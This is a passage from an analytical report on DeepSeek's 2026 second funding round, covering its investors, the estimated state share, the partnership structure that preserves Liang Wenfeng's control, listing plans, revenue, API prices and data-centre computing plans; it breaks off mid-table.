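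The memory chip maker CXMT is harder to trace. The Information named the company and its chairman, Zhu Yiming, but gave no amounts, and no vehicle in the register carries either name. The best candidate is Hangzhou Shixi Zhaoyi No. 1, a fund whose name combines the Chinese names of Stony Creek (Shixi) and GigaDevice (Zhaoyi). Zhu founded GigaDevice, so money from him or CXMT could well have gone into this fund.

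Investing indirectly would not have been unusual. 杨 reports that some industrial companies could take part only by first becoming limited partners in an investment firm's fund, which then joined the holding partnership. The Hefei state bodies may also have invested this way, either through the same fund as CXMT, which is based in Hefei, or through another one. Only the funds' own lists of partners could confirm these guesses about CXMT and Hefei.

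Monolith's fund is the best-documented example of a single entry in the register that represents many investors. 杨 traced money in the fund to 13 listed companies, including the question-and-answer site Zhihu, the video site Bilibili, the tea chain Mixue, Zijin Mining and the AI chip designer MetaX. The 7.5 billion yuan in the table is the total the fund paid, and much of it came from outside investors.

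### What the investors could sell to DeepSeek, or buy from it

DeepSeek's investors include a large part of Chinese industry, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) says, but financial firms supplied almost half of the money. The totals below are again estimates, and the percentages are of the full 105.5 billion yuan.

| Group | Investors | Billion yuan | Share of the round |
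|---|---|---|---|
| Financial firms | CITIC Securities, Monolith, China Life, CPE, Loyal Valley Capital, Boyu, Shixiang, IDG Capital, Gaorong, Legend Capital, CICC, Hengdian Capital, Hongzhuo Capital | 49.0 | 46% |
| Internet | Tencent, Meituan, NetEase, Trip.com, Xiaohongshu | 18.0 | 17% |
| Telecoms | China Mobile, China Telecom | 11.0 | 10% |
| Batteries and cars | CATL, Geely | 11.0 | 10% |
| Devices | vivo, Midea, Luxshare | 8.9 | 8% |
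| Chips | Stony Creek, SMIC-linked fund, GigaDevice | 6.7 | 6% |
| Government AI fund | National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1.0 | 1% |

DeepSeek wanted investors that could be useful to its business, according to 杨. But no report describes a contract between DeepSeek and any investor accompanying the investment. The sources mostly describe what each industry could do for DeepSeek.

CATL has the clearest interest as a supplier because it wants to sell power equipment to AI data centres, although nobody has reported a sale to DeepSeek. 刘 similarly connects the chip investors with the supply of computing power. GigaDevice and CXMT, for instance, both make memory chips, but it is unknown whether DeepSeek's servers use them.

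The telecoms companies run cloud services and have many business customers, as 刘 points out, so they could rent computing power to DeepSeek or sell its models to companies.

The internet and device companies are more likely to be customers. Tencent, Meituan and Xiaohongshu could use a model to answer questions or recommend things in their social, shopping and content services, and vivo and Midea could build one into phones and appliances. People familiar with the deal told 杨 that some of the internet platforms would later work with DeepSeek, but did not say which ones or on what.

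Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so none of these companies needs to own part of DeepSeek to use them. Investors might get closer technical help or earlier access, but there is no evidence that DeepSeek promised either. A company like CATL, which wants DeepSeek as a customer, therefore has a stronger business reason to invest than one that only wants a chatbot in its app.

杨 reports that financial investors looked mainly at the valuation, their costs and the return they could expect. Some prospective investors decided to wait after accounting for taxes and fees. Many others gave support for Chinese AI models as one of their reasons for investing. Investors who also hope to profit can easily give such a reason, and it is impossible to tell how much it influenced them.

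### How the state's share rose from 2% to 27%

The Information reported in October that state-backed investors supplied about 27% of the second round, compared with 2% of the first. The register largely confirms the 27% figure, but deriving that exact number from it is not straightforward.

According to 智东西, The Information reported that China Mobile, China Telecom, CICC, CITIC Securities and China Life each paid 2 to 8 billion yuan, and that the national AI fund paid another 1 billion. The estimates from the register fall within the 2 to 8 billion range.

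| State-backed investor | Estimated payment (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| China Mobile | 8.0 |
| CITIC Securities | 8.0 |
| China Life | 5.0 |
| China Telecom | 3.0 |
| CICC | 2.0 |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1.0 |
| Total | 27.0 |

That is 27 billion yuan, but only 25.6% of 105.5 billion. The Information must have counted another 1 to 2 billion to get a share that rounds to 27%. The SMIC-linked fund's 1.7 billion would explain the difference, because it brings the share to 27.2% and The Information describes SMIC as state-owned. The Information also reported a 19% state share across both rounds, which is closer to the 18.9% calculated with the SMIC-linked fund than to the 17.9% calculated without it.

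This does not prove that The Information counted the SMIC-linked fund. Any of several other partners that paid 1.5 billion yuan could also account for the gap, as could Hefei money inside a private fund. But the uncertainty is less than two percentage points, so the increase is large either way.

The 2% figure for June is a share of a total that included Liang's own 20 billion yuan. State-backed money made up about 3% of what outsiders invested in that round, so a fair comparison is a rise from 3% to 27%. In yuan, it grew from about 1 billion to between 27 and 29 billion.

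Almost all of that increase came from state-controlled companies, which have their own businesses and shareholders. The national AI fund put in no more than before, and its share of the funding fell from 2% in the first round to 1% in the second. China Mobile's 8 billion may reflect government policy, a phone company's wish for a stake in a leading AI developer, or both. The percentage is also a share of the round's funding, not of DeepSeek's ownership. The second-round shares of all these investors, including the SMIC-linked fund, come to about 4.7% of the company.

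Counting by partner misses state money invested indirectly, because a private equity vehicle counts as entirely private even if one of its limited partners is a government fund. The true state share could therefore be higher than 27%, but no source gives enough detail to estimate how much higher.

### The national AI fund's second investment

The Information and later 东方财富网 listed the national AI fund among the second-round investors, although it is not one of the 31 partners. The fund almost certainly bought its new shares directly from DeepSeek, as it did in June. 敖 reported that the first-round register showed the fund with a direct stake of about 0.28%.

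The shares DeepSeek issued outside the partnership in November make up 0.16% of the company. Their price of about 0.98 billion yuan matches the fund's reported payment.

The fund could instead have joined through another partner's vehicle, but then another buyer must have paid almost exactly the same sum for those shares, which would be quite a coincidence. If the fund did buy the shares, it now holds about 0.39% of DeepSeek, including its original stake, which November's new shares diluted from 0.28% to 0.23%.

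### Who does not appear

JD.com is the only outside investor from the first round that has no visible part in the second. It held about 10% of the first partnership. No source explains its apparent absence, and it may have invested through another investor's fund.

Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu, Huawei and Xiaomi do not appear in the register. Several of them train models that compete with DeepSeek's, but so does Tencent, which invested in both rounds. The Big Fund is again absent.

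No foreign company is on the list, and all the named vehicles appear to be Chinese companies or funds. Foreign money could still be involved, because the register lists only the partners, and some of them are funds whose own backers are not shown.

Some investors who wanted to take part could not. A person familiar with the matter told 杨 that DeepSeek vetted the people and companies behind the funds and rejected one prospective backer that several fund managers had been courting. One state-owned investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to invest through a structure like the holding partnership.

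## What the investors received and what they gave up

Investors pay into Hangzhou Chengyan, a holding partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. They benefit if that stake gains value, but they do not become DeepSeek shareholders themselves. One state-owned investor could not accept this structure.

Another company, Hangzhou Chengce, controls the partnership's votes at DeepSeek. Liang owns 99% of it and Tao Sha the other 1%, according to 金融界's *宇树科技IPO定价出炉，梁文锋旗下DeepSeek获战略配售* (2026). If DeepSeek's shareholders had to vote on a merger and all 31 investor partners opposed it, Hangzhou Chengce could still cast the partnership's whole 17.265% in favour.

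Most reports on the register call Hangzhou Chengce the "executive partner", meaning the one that runs the partnership's affairs. It must also be the general partner, because a limited partnership needs at least one. 钛媒体 reports that all the investors joined as limited partners, which leaves only Hangzhou Chengce among the 32 partners. 刘 also calls it the general partner, and adds that the same company runs Hangzhou Chengli, the partnership for June's investors.

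The partnership agreement is not public. Such agreements sometimes let the limited partners remove a general partner for serious misconduct, or require their consent to certain decisions. No report mentions either right in this deal.

### How a share of 83.33% became 0.0001%

The founder did not give up control when the investors joined, even though Hangzhou Chengce's share of the holding partnership fell from 83.33% to 0.0001%.

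Liang and Hangzhou Chengce set up the partnership in August as its only two members, according to DoNews's *梁文锋在杭州成立企业管理咨询合伙企业* (2026). Its capital was 6,000 yuan, so Hangzhou Chengce's 83.33% share was 5,000 yuan and Liang's share was 1,000. In November Liang withdrew as a direct partner and the investors raised the capital to 3,438,979,000 yuan. A contribution of 5,000 yuan is 0.000145% of that, which rounds to 0.0001%.

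So Hangzhou Chengce probably still has the same 5,000 yuan in the partnership. According to the register, the partnership holds 3,438,974 yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital. A thousand times that is 3,438,974,000 yuan, exactly 5,000 less than the partnership's own capital. The investors evidently registered 1,000 yuan in the partnership for every yuan of DeepSeek's capital it bought, and the remaining 5,000 is the general partner's.

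The general partner's smaller share did not reduce its control, because its authority comes from its role. Fund managers often contribute 1% or less of the money and still make the decisions. The share does affect how profits are divided, and on that basis almost all of them belong to the investors. Fund managers usually also take a fee or a cut of the gains, but no source reports whether Hangzhou Chengce does.

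### Liang's votes and ownership after both rounds

DeepSeek has five direct shareholders. 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地* (2026) gives their percentages from the November register. The earlier percentages come from the same register and from a DeepSeek statement that the robot maker Unitree published when DeepSeek bought shares in its listing.

| Direct shareholder | After the first round | After the second round | Who decides its votes |
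|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 60.19% | 49.70% | Liang |
| Liang himself | 31.01% | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (second-round investors) | None | 17.27% | Liang, through Hangzhou Chengce |
| Hangzhou Chengli (first-round investors) | 8.52% | 7.04% | Liang, through Hangzhou Chengce |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.28% | 0.39% | The fund |

According to DeepSeek's statement, as quoted by 金融界, Liang controlled 99.7207% of the company after the first round. The statement is the best evidence of his control because it comes from DeepSeek itself and Unitree included it in a stock-exchange filing. The four holdings he controls in the new register add up to 99.6075%. The second round brought in more than 100 billion yuan of outside money and reduced Liang's share of the votes by about a tenth of a percentage point.

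Even that small loss went to the AI fund, which bought the shares issued outside the partnership. 川观新闻 reports that the fund subscribed 32,237 yuan of DeepSeek's new registered capital.

Liang's stake in DeepSeek is harder to establish because it depends on his share of Ningbo Cheng'en. If he owned all of Ningbo Cheng'en, he would have 75.3% of DeepSeek. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts his direct and indirect ownership at about 67.42%, without showing the calculation. In July, 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) put his ownership after the first round at 84.29%, which November's new shares would have diluted to 69.6%.

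The two estimates imply that Liang owns 84% or 89% of Ningbo Cheng'en. The other members of that partnership would then own between 6% and 8% of DeepSeek, and the outside investors from both rounds own 24.7%. Liang probably owns a little over two-thirds of DeepSeek and controls almost all the votes.

Given these percentages, ordinary votes would have been worth little to the investors. Chinese company law requires a two-thirds majority for the biggest decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's articles. Liang's own shares and those of Ningbo Cheng'en total 75.3%. Even if every outside investor from both rounds had a vote and they all voted together, they could not block such a decision.

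Venture investors rarely hold a majority, so they usually rely on a board seat and a contractual veto over certain decisions. 虎嗅网 reports that the first-round investors got no board seats. No source mentions board seats for the second-round investors, or a veto for investors in either round.

### Which first-round terms continued

The first round's terms are known mainly from a report in The Information, which cited people with knowledge of the deal. *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026) describes that report in detail. The evidence for the second round is less complete.

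| Term | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | None, except for the AI fund | None for investors in the partnership, according to 郑 |
| Lock-up | Five years, except for the AI fund | Possibly three years; final length unknown |
| Financial information | Privileged access | Not reported |
| Priority in later rounds | Yes | Not reported for new investors |
| Checks on who is behind each fund | Yes | Yes, according to a source of 杨 |
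| AI fund's position | Direct shareholder with votes and no lock-up | Bought more shares directly; lock-up on these not reported |

The separation of money and votes is the best supported of these terms because the press does not have to rely on unnamed sources for it. The register shows that the same general partner is in charge of both partnerships.

The lock-up is much less certain. Under the original terms, investors in June's first round could not have sold until mid-2031. In late August, an investor told the business magazine Caijing that the second round's lock-up might be only three years (邹, 2026, *DeepSeek上市进度加快，朱一明参与投资*). After a listing, when investors could sell would depend on the exchange's rules. First-round investors were negotiating to change their terms to match.

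Those talks took place almost three months before DeepSeek registered the round, and the November reports on the register do not give a final length. Three years is a better guess than a repeat of the five years, but it is based on one person's account of unfinished negotiations.

Investors with a right to financial information can normally see accounts that the public cannot. Nobody has reported whether second-round investors have this right. 杨 reports that they could get little material about DeepSeek while deciding whether to invest, so they paid billions of yuan on less information than they would usually expect. They may still have the right, because a company can be secretive before a deal and open with its investors afterwards.

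First-round investors had a priority right in this round. The same right would be worth less to this round's new investors, because DeepSeek's next share sale may well be its stock market listing.

DeepSeek also continued to check who was behind each fund. According to 陈, the purpose in June was to keep shares from ending up with unknown owners. The check gives DeepSeek a say over investors two or three steps removed from it, such as the listed companies with money in Monolith's fund.

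Some investors tried to get better terms through their fund managers but were mostly told that there was no room to negotiate, a person familiar with the matter told 杨.

The AI fund's 0.39% stake is too small to change the outcome of any vote. Because the fund owns its stake directly, it does have a shareholder's legal rights against DeepSeek, such as asking to inspect its accounts, and in the first round it was free to sell. China Mobile, CITIC Securities and China Life, the state-controlled companies that supplied about a quarter of the second round, got none of this. They are limited partners like the other investors, so the large increase in state money brought the state almost no additional votes.

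The investment may still have brought influence. A government has other ways to influence a company that needs its permission to list shares and build data centres, but that influence does not come from the terms of this round.

### What a Shanghai listing would change

邹 reported that DeepSeek planned to apply as early as the end of 2026 for a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, and to list in 2027. The listing would replace some of the investors' private terms with public rules.

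Mainland China's rules have generally set three waiting periods for selling shares that existed before a listing. Ordinary shareholders must wait one year from the day of the listing, and controlling shareholders must wait three. Investors who bought new shares in the 12 months before the company applied to list must wait three years from their purchase. This last rule is meant to stop people from buying just before a listing and selling straight after it.

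If DeepSeek applies before the middle of 2027, every outside investor will have bought within those 12 months. First-round investors could then sell from mid-2029, two years earlier than their original terms allowed, and second-round investors from about November 2029. This probably explains the three years in the August talks. Under a five-year lock-up, investors would still have been unable to sell long after the exchange allowed it, and a lock-up shorter than three years would have had no effect.

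Liang's control of both partnerships gives him the investors' votes, but it could also delay their exit, because regulators often apply the controlling shareholder's waiting period to other holdings under the same control. If they did so here, the three years would start on the day of the listing, and a mid-2027 listing would keep the investors waiting until mid-2030.

This may be one reason for DeepSeek's planned restructuring after the round, which Bloomberg reported in October, according to TechNode. 邹 had already reported in August that DeepSeek was adjusting its investment structure to meet the STAR Market's requirements. Neither report gives details. To list, DeepSeek would have to convert its operating company from a limited liability company to a joint-stock company. The restructuring could also turn the investors into direct shareholders with votes, but no source reports such a plan.

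The listing would dilute existing shareholders. 邹 notes that a company with more than 400 million yuan of share capital must offer at least 10% of its shares to the public. DeepSeek's registered capital is about 20 million yuan, but it can convert part of its reserves into share capital when it becomes a joint-stock company. The effect on Liang's votes can be calculated by assuming that DeepSeek sells exactly 10% in new shares and nothing else changes.

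| Votes that Liang controls | Now | After a listing | After both partnerships have sold everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own shares and Ningbo Cheng'en's | 75.3% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| The two investor partnerships' shares | 24.3% | 21.9% | 0% |
| Total | 99.6% | 89.6% | 67.8% |

The last column matters because the investors' votes transfer with their shares. When a partnership sells on the exchange, Liang loses those votes to the buyer. He would still have just over two-thirds of the votes after every current investor had left, enough to pass any resolution on his own. A larger offering would take him below two-thirds but leave him well above half.

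A listed company also has to publish a prospectus and regular accounts. Privileged access to financial information would then lose most of its value, because everyone could read the main figures. Investors who had seen little before paying would get audited figures. Private rights such as priority in later rounds normally end when a company lists.

If DeepSeek does not list, investors depend entirely on their contracts. Many Chinese venture deals let investors demand their money back, with interest, if the company misses a deadline for listing. No report mentions such a clause in this round. Without one, investors would have to wait out the lock-up and then find a private buyer whom DeepSeek would accept.

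### The argument over founder control

Liang's defenders see these terms as protection for research that may take years to produce results. Many in China's AI industry believe DeepSeek achieved its R1 breakthrough because no outside investors were pressing it to make money, 陈 reports. People close to Liang told The Information that he wants AI to be open source and available to everyone, and that the five-year lock-up was meant to filter out investors looking for a quick sale. The restriction was unusual, since shares in private companies such as ByteDance and OpenAI change hands regularly.

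Liang's remarks fit this account. According to 虎嗅网, he has said that the few dozen people who started DeepSeek never thought about how much they would make or about going public, and that anyone who had would not have joined.

The no-vote rule protects research, but it adds less protection than its defenders suggest. Liang's own side has three-quarters of the votes, so he could have ignored the investors anyway. The rule's practical benefit is that he avoids board meetings with investors' representatives and negotiations over vetoes.

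The lock-up was also supposed to select patient investors, but that argument has weakened since June. According to 邹, first-round investors were happy just to be allowed to invest, whereas second-round investors cared more about how they would exit. If the lock-up is now three years, DeepSeek has accepted investors who are less patient than it originally wanted. A listing would also add unvetted shareholders who could sell on any trading day. They could not outvote Liang either, but a falling share price would make it harder to keep researchers who are paid partly in options.

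刘 recalls that Liang used to say he was in no hurry to list and that listing was not the aim. He may have concluded that DeepSeek needs more money than private investors can supply. But a founder who mainly wanted to avoid short-term pressure would not normally take the company public.

Critics worry about what happens if Liang is wrong. The July commentary on 虎嗅网, which is fairly sympathetic to the structure, describes a scenario in which DeepSeek makes poor technical choices, nobody can overrule them, and the damage stays hidden while investors are unable to sell. When the lock-up ends and the staff's options become available, investors and researchers would leave together and the valuation would fall.

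In one example, it criticised DeepSeek for staying out of multimodal AI, meaning models that handle images and other media as well as text. By September, however, DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash, which DoNews describes as a multimodal model. DeepSeek evidently changed course without any investor having a vote, though it may have been working on the model long before the criticism appeared. One case doesn't show that Liang will always correct his mistakes, but it does show that competition can put pressure on him even when shareholders can't.

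The criticism is more convincing about conflicts of interest. Liang also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, and DeepSeek could in principle rent computers from it, lend it money or share staff with it on terms that favour one side. There is no evidence that it has done so at investors' expense. A veto would normally cover such deals, but these investors apparently have none. A listing would help, because listed companies have to disclose large transactions with their controlling shareholder, who generally cannot vote on them.

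Seven of the eight outside investors in June's partnership invested again in the autumn, paying about 43% more per share on terms they already knew. They could have kept their first stake and declined the second, so their decision to reinvest suggests, but does not prove, that they found the lack of votes tolerable.

But their return mainly shows that they expected the shares to rise. Far more people wanted to invest than DeepSeek would accept, so an investor who insisted on a veto would have lost their place to someone else. The known reasons for staying out also support this reading. They were taxes, fees and one state-owned investor's internal rule. No report mentions anyone who turned DeepSeek down because they distrusted Liang's judgement.

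Liang's own stake gives the investors one safeguard that is not in any contract. He owns about two-thirds of DeepSeek, including the stake he bought in June with 20 billion yuan of his own money, so he would bear most of the cost of any mistake and has good reason to avoid waste. This protects the investors less if he knowingly chooses research over profit, because he has told them that DeepSeek is interested only in making AI more intelligent. He can afford to accept a lower return for that, and they cannot stop him.

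## The case that DeepSeek's business and computing plans justified the price

DeepSeek's business was growing fast by the time the second round closed. The company raised its prices steeply in August 2026, says it kept its customers, and reached $1 billion of annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) in September. It was also short of computing power, so new money could increase revenue as well as improve its models. 东方财富网 attributes investors' enthusiasm for the round to this ability to earn money. On this view, 500 billion yuan was a fair price for a company with more customers than it could serve.

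### Revenue of $1 billion a year

The Information reported the revenue figure on 24 September in *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. Two people with direct knowledge said that annualised revenue had more than doubled from less than $500 million a few months earlier. According to 张 in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*, Liang himself had given investors the new figure at a recent meeting. Almost all of the revenue comes from the API, through which other companies pay to use DeepSeek's models in their software. The chatbot is free and has no advertising.

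A month earlier, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* had reported revenue of only about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) from January to July, roughly ten times the total for all of 2025. An annual rate of $1 billion is $83 million a month, so by September DeepSeek was earning more in one month than it had in the first seven months of the year. Both reports can be right only if revenue was climbing steeply. An annual rate just under $500 million is about $40 million a month, more than half of the seven-month total, so that rate must either date from the very end of the period or have been well below $500 million.

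The pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan ($74 billion) was 74 times annualised revenue. Suppose an investor buys in at the post-money valuation of 605.5 billion yuan and wants a return of 15% a year for five years, and that the market then values DeepSeek at 10 times its revenue. DeepSeek would need annual revenue of about $18 billion by that point. That is 18 times September's rate, or growth of 79% a year, before allowing for any dilution. A company that has just grown tenfold might manage it, but very few companies keep up such growth for five years.

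DeepSeek's margins give the price some support. 张 reports that the API had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, higher than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. At that margin, DeepSeek spent about 17 yuan to serve every 100 yuan of API sales. But gross margin normally excludes the cost of training new models, and training uses more than 70% of DeepSeek's computing power.

That split also means current revenue understates what DeepSeek could earn. If it used all its computers to serve customers, it could handle more than three times as much work. At today's prices, and with enough demand, annualised revenue would exceed $3 billion and the multiple would fall to about 22. But DeepSeek would then have no new models, and customers would soon leave for competitors that had them.

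Liang has no such plan in any case, and he told the same meeting that increasing revenue was not a priority. In a conversation with investors that Liu dates to July, he reportedly compared some of today's business opportunities to sesame seeds beside the long-term prize of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. An investor who agrees won't care much how the price compares with this year's revenue. But that belief could justify 300 billion yuan or a trillion as easily as 500 billion.

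### What the August price rise shows about demand

DeepSeek (2026) announced new API prices on 13 August, and they took effect at midnight Beijing time on 17 August. It charges by the token, a word or piece of a word, for both the text a customer sends (input) and the text the model writes (output). Input costs much less when DeepSeek has recently processed the same text and stored the result. The prices in the table are in yuan per million tokens and come from 张, *DeepSeek宣布API涨价，8月17日起峰值价格最高涨至27元，新版V4 Pro正式上线*.

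| Model and type of text | Old price | New off-peak price | New peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, output | 2 | 4.5 | 9 |
| V4-Flash, new input | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| V4-Flash, stored input | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| V4-Pro, output | 6 | 13.5 | 27 |
| V4-Pro, new input | 3 | 4.5 | 9 |
| V4-Pro, stored input | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

DeepSeek raised the price of V4-Flash output from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak times, and of V4-Pro output from $0.87 to $3.96, according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026). Anthropic was charging $50 for its Fable 5 model, almost 13 times V4-Pro's new peak price. DeepSeek said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably", which suggests it was short of computers at busy times.

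The increase was smaller in practice than the peak prices suggest. By early September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page listed peak hours as only seven hours a day from Monday to Friday, or 35 of the 168 hours in a week. A customer who used the models evenly throughout the week would pay about 2.7 times the previous price for output.

For V4-Pro, the new prices also partly reversed an earlier cut. The model cost $3.48 per million output tokens when it came out in April, according to the software company Apidog. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026) records that DeepSeek made a 75% cut permanent on 22 May. August's peak price was only 14% above the launch price, and the off-peak price was 43% below it. V4-Flash had cost $0.28 since April, so its customers faced a larger increase over the launch price.

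Liang told investors that the price rise had not driven customers away. If so, that is good evidence of pricing power, since sellers of interchangeable products usually lose buyers when they multiply their prices. But he was raising money from those investors, and the new prices were only about five weeks old when the figure came out. A business that has built its software around one model may need longer than that to test another and switch.

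The revenue figure doesn't settle the question either. If annualised revenue was just under $500 million before the price rise, higher prices could account for all of the growth to $1 billion, even if customers used somewhat less. If it was far below $500 million, usage must have grown too.

Better evidence of demand comes from OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. 刘 reports that V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek released on 10 September, processed 15.8 trillion tokens there in the week of 14 September and 59.2 trillion in the week of 9 November, more than any other model in the world. Some of those developers had presumably switched from V4-Flash, but growth of that size leaves little doubt that developers still wanted DeepSeek's models after the price rise.

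Estimating revenue from that usage is much harder. If V4.1 Flash costs the same as V4-Flash at off-peak times, November's weekly total would be worth between about $20 million a year, if all of it were stored input, and $2 billion, if all of it were output. Other companies can also run DeepSeek's open models on their own computers, so DeepSeek may have earned nothing from some of the tokens.

### Good models that anyone can copy

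DeepSeek released its V4 models in April. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) and V4-Flash has 284 billion, according to index.vn. Both can take in a million tokens at once. The finished version of V4-Pro followed on 13 August, with improvements for agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps.

Independent rankings placed that version among the world's leading models but not at the top. 刘 reports that it ranked ninth on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and about eighth on Arena.ai, where users vote on models' answers. Among open models on Arena.ai, it ranked second, behind Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Arena.ai result was based on few votes at that point.

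The commercial argument for the models therefore depends on how good they are for their price. Rai describes talk of a DeepSeek "death zone", in which models that cost more or do less than DeepSeek's have no market. Some developers thought the August prices had weakened this advantage. One told 刘 that DeepSeek was no longer cheap and cost the same as similar models, and another complained that V4-Pro was poor value at peak prices.

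The open licence also limits how much DeepSeek can charge. It lets any company modify V4 and sell access to it, so a cloud provider with spare computers can sell V4 for less than DeepSeek does. Developers like open models partly for this reason, and their popularity brings DeepSeek paying customers. But an investor valuing DeepSeek's future profits has to assume that it can run its models more cheaply than others, or that it will keep releasing better ones.

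### A gigawatt in Inner Mongolia

The round's largest known purpose is to pay for computing. DeepSeek planned to spend part of the money on its own data centres, the main one being a large site in Inner Mongolia, according to Dina's summary of the Bloomberg report.

The site is at Ulanqab, about 350 kilometres north-west of Beijing, where an average temperature of around 4°C makes cooling computers cheaper. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), DeepSeek wants to add one gigawatt of capacity, measured by the electricity the equipment can draw. It would build part of this itself, lease the rest, and have at least some of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. No Chinese company was yet operating an AI data centre of that size, although American companies were planning sites of three and five gigawatts.

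In September, Bloomberg's sources said that DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at the Inner Mongolia site. These would provide only part of the site's capacity, and DeepSeek would use them to run models, not train them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, but it has advertised for engineers to work on gigawatt-scale data centres, in a job notice that the technology outlet 量子位 described on 9 June.

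DeepSeek reportedly also wants to double its staff and design its own inference chip (a chip for running finished models). Even a thousand more people, at an assumed 3 million yuan a year each, would cost 3 billion yuan a year, about 3% of the round. The chip's cost is harder to estimate, and a factory would still have to make it.

### What 105.5 billion yuan could buy

AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) estimates the value of the 160,000 chips at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each. The estimate comes from a Taiwanese technology site, and neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has published a price, so it is only a starting point. At the exchange rate The Information used for the round, each chip would cost about 107,000 yuan.

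The estimate below depends on two more assumptions, both rough guesses. The first is that chips make up half the cost of a finished data centre, with servers, networks, buildings, power and cooling making up the rest. The second is that each chip, with its share of that equipment, draws two kilowatts.

| | Huawei order | Full gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 160,000 | 500,000 |
| Electricity (gigawatts) | 0.32 | 1 |
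| Cost of the chips (billion yuan) | 17 | 53 |
| Cost of the finished data centre (billion yuan) | 34 | 107 |
| Share of the second round | 32% | 101% |

So the round would pay for roughly one gigawatt, which is what DeepSeek plans to add. The cost depends heavily on the power assumed per chip, ranging from about 71 billion yuan at three kilowatts to about 142 billion at 1.5 kilowatts. Leasing would spread some of the cost over many years. DeepSeek also has whatever remains of the 51 billion yuan from June.

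Running the site would also be expensive. At an assumed 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, using a gigawatt continuously would cost 3.5 billion yuan a year in electricity, more than half of DeepSeek's annualised revenue in September. The plan makes financial sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

The estimate makes the size of the round look reasonable. A gigawatt of computing would cost roughly 100 billion yuan, and DeepSeek's original target of 50 billion would have covered about half.

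But a need for money doesn't determine the price of the shares. DeepSeek could have raised the same 105.5 billion yuan at the first round's valuation of about 351 billion and bought the same computers. The new shares would then have made up 23.1% of the company instead of 17.4%, so the existing owners, mainly Liang, would have given up more of it.

If a shortage of computing power limits DeepSeek's sales, each yuan it spends on computers brings in more revenue than it would at a company with idle machines, so investors may pay more for its shares. How much more depends on whether DeepSeek can get the chips.

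### Money cannot buy the chips any faster

A shortage of high-end memory was limiting Huawei's output of the 950DT to a few hundred thousand chips in 2026, and filling DeepSeek's order could take more than a year, according to 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026). At two kilowatts per chip, filling the whole gigawatt with 950DTs could require more chips than Huawei would make that year.

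Other buyers want Huawei's chips too. Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all approached Huawei about new orders for its Ascend 950 series after V4 came out in April. Tencent, a large investor in DeepSeek, is thus also competing with it for chips. American export controls make the shortage harder to fix, as index.vn notes, because they stop Chinese factories from buying the best chipmaking machines.

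Training is a separate problem. It takes most of DeepSeek's computing power, and the company doesn't currently plan to use the 950DT for it, even though Huawei designed the chip partly for that purpose. According to leaked remarks attributed to Liang, he relies on Nvidia chips, whose sale to China the United States restricts. DeepSeek was already facing accusations that it had used banned Nvidia chips to get round American sanctions when Bloomberg's *DeepSeek, startup chinesa de IA, monta datacenter bilionário de 1 GW* (2026) reported the data centre plan. Tighter controls or stricter enforcement could slow its research however much cash it has. The Huawei cluster would help with training indirectly, by freeing chips that now serve customers.

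DeepSeek may be able to ease the shortage by running its smaller models on graphics chips made for video games. Liang told investors that these models ran well on such chips in internal tests and could handle most everyday tasks, 张 reports. If this works at scale, DeepSeek could serve additional customers without using its best chips.

The shortage was visible by mid-November. Free users reported that DeepSeek had cut off their access after less than two hours, limited each message to about 40,000 characters and closed long conversations after a week of inactivity, or 72 hours in some cases. Some notices cited insufficient computing power. 刘 adds that the service had suffered at least five disruptions since the start of October, including a five-hour outage on the 15th.

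Supporters of the valuation can fairly read the rationing as a sign of strong demand. Free users pay nothing, so limiting them doesn't directly reduce DeepSeek's revenue, and the API had separate rules. However, the disruptions also affected the paid APIs for V4-Pro and V4.1 Flash. The new data centre is unlikely to help before late 2027. Until then, DeepSeek can lease more computers, if it can find them, or ration the ones it has.

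DeepSeek also expects to cut V4-Pro's price sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrive in volume, according to 电脑商情在线's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). If it does, part of the revenue growth after August came from a chip shortage that the new funding is meant to end. Sales could still rise, but DeepSeek would have to sell far more tokens to earn the same amount.

### The price came before the results

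Most of the evidence for the business case appeared after DeepSeek had named its price in mid-July.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek releases V4 |
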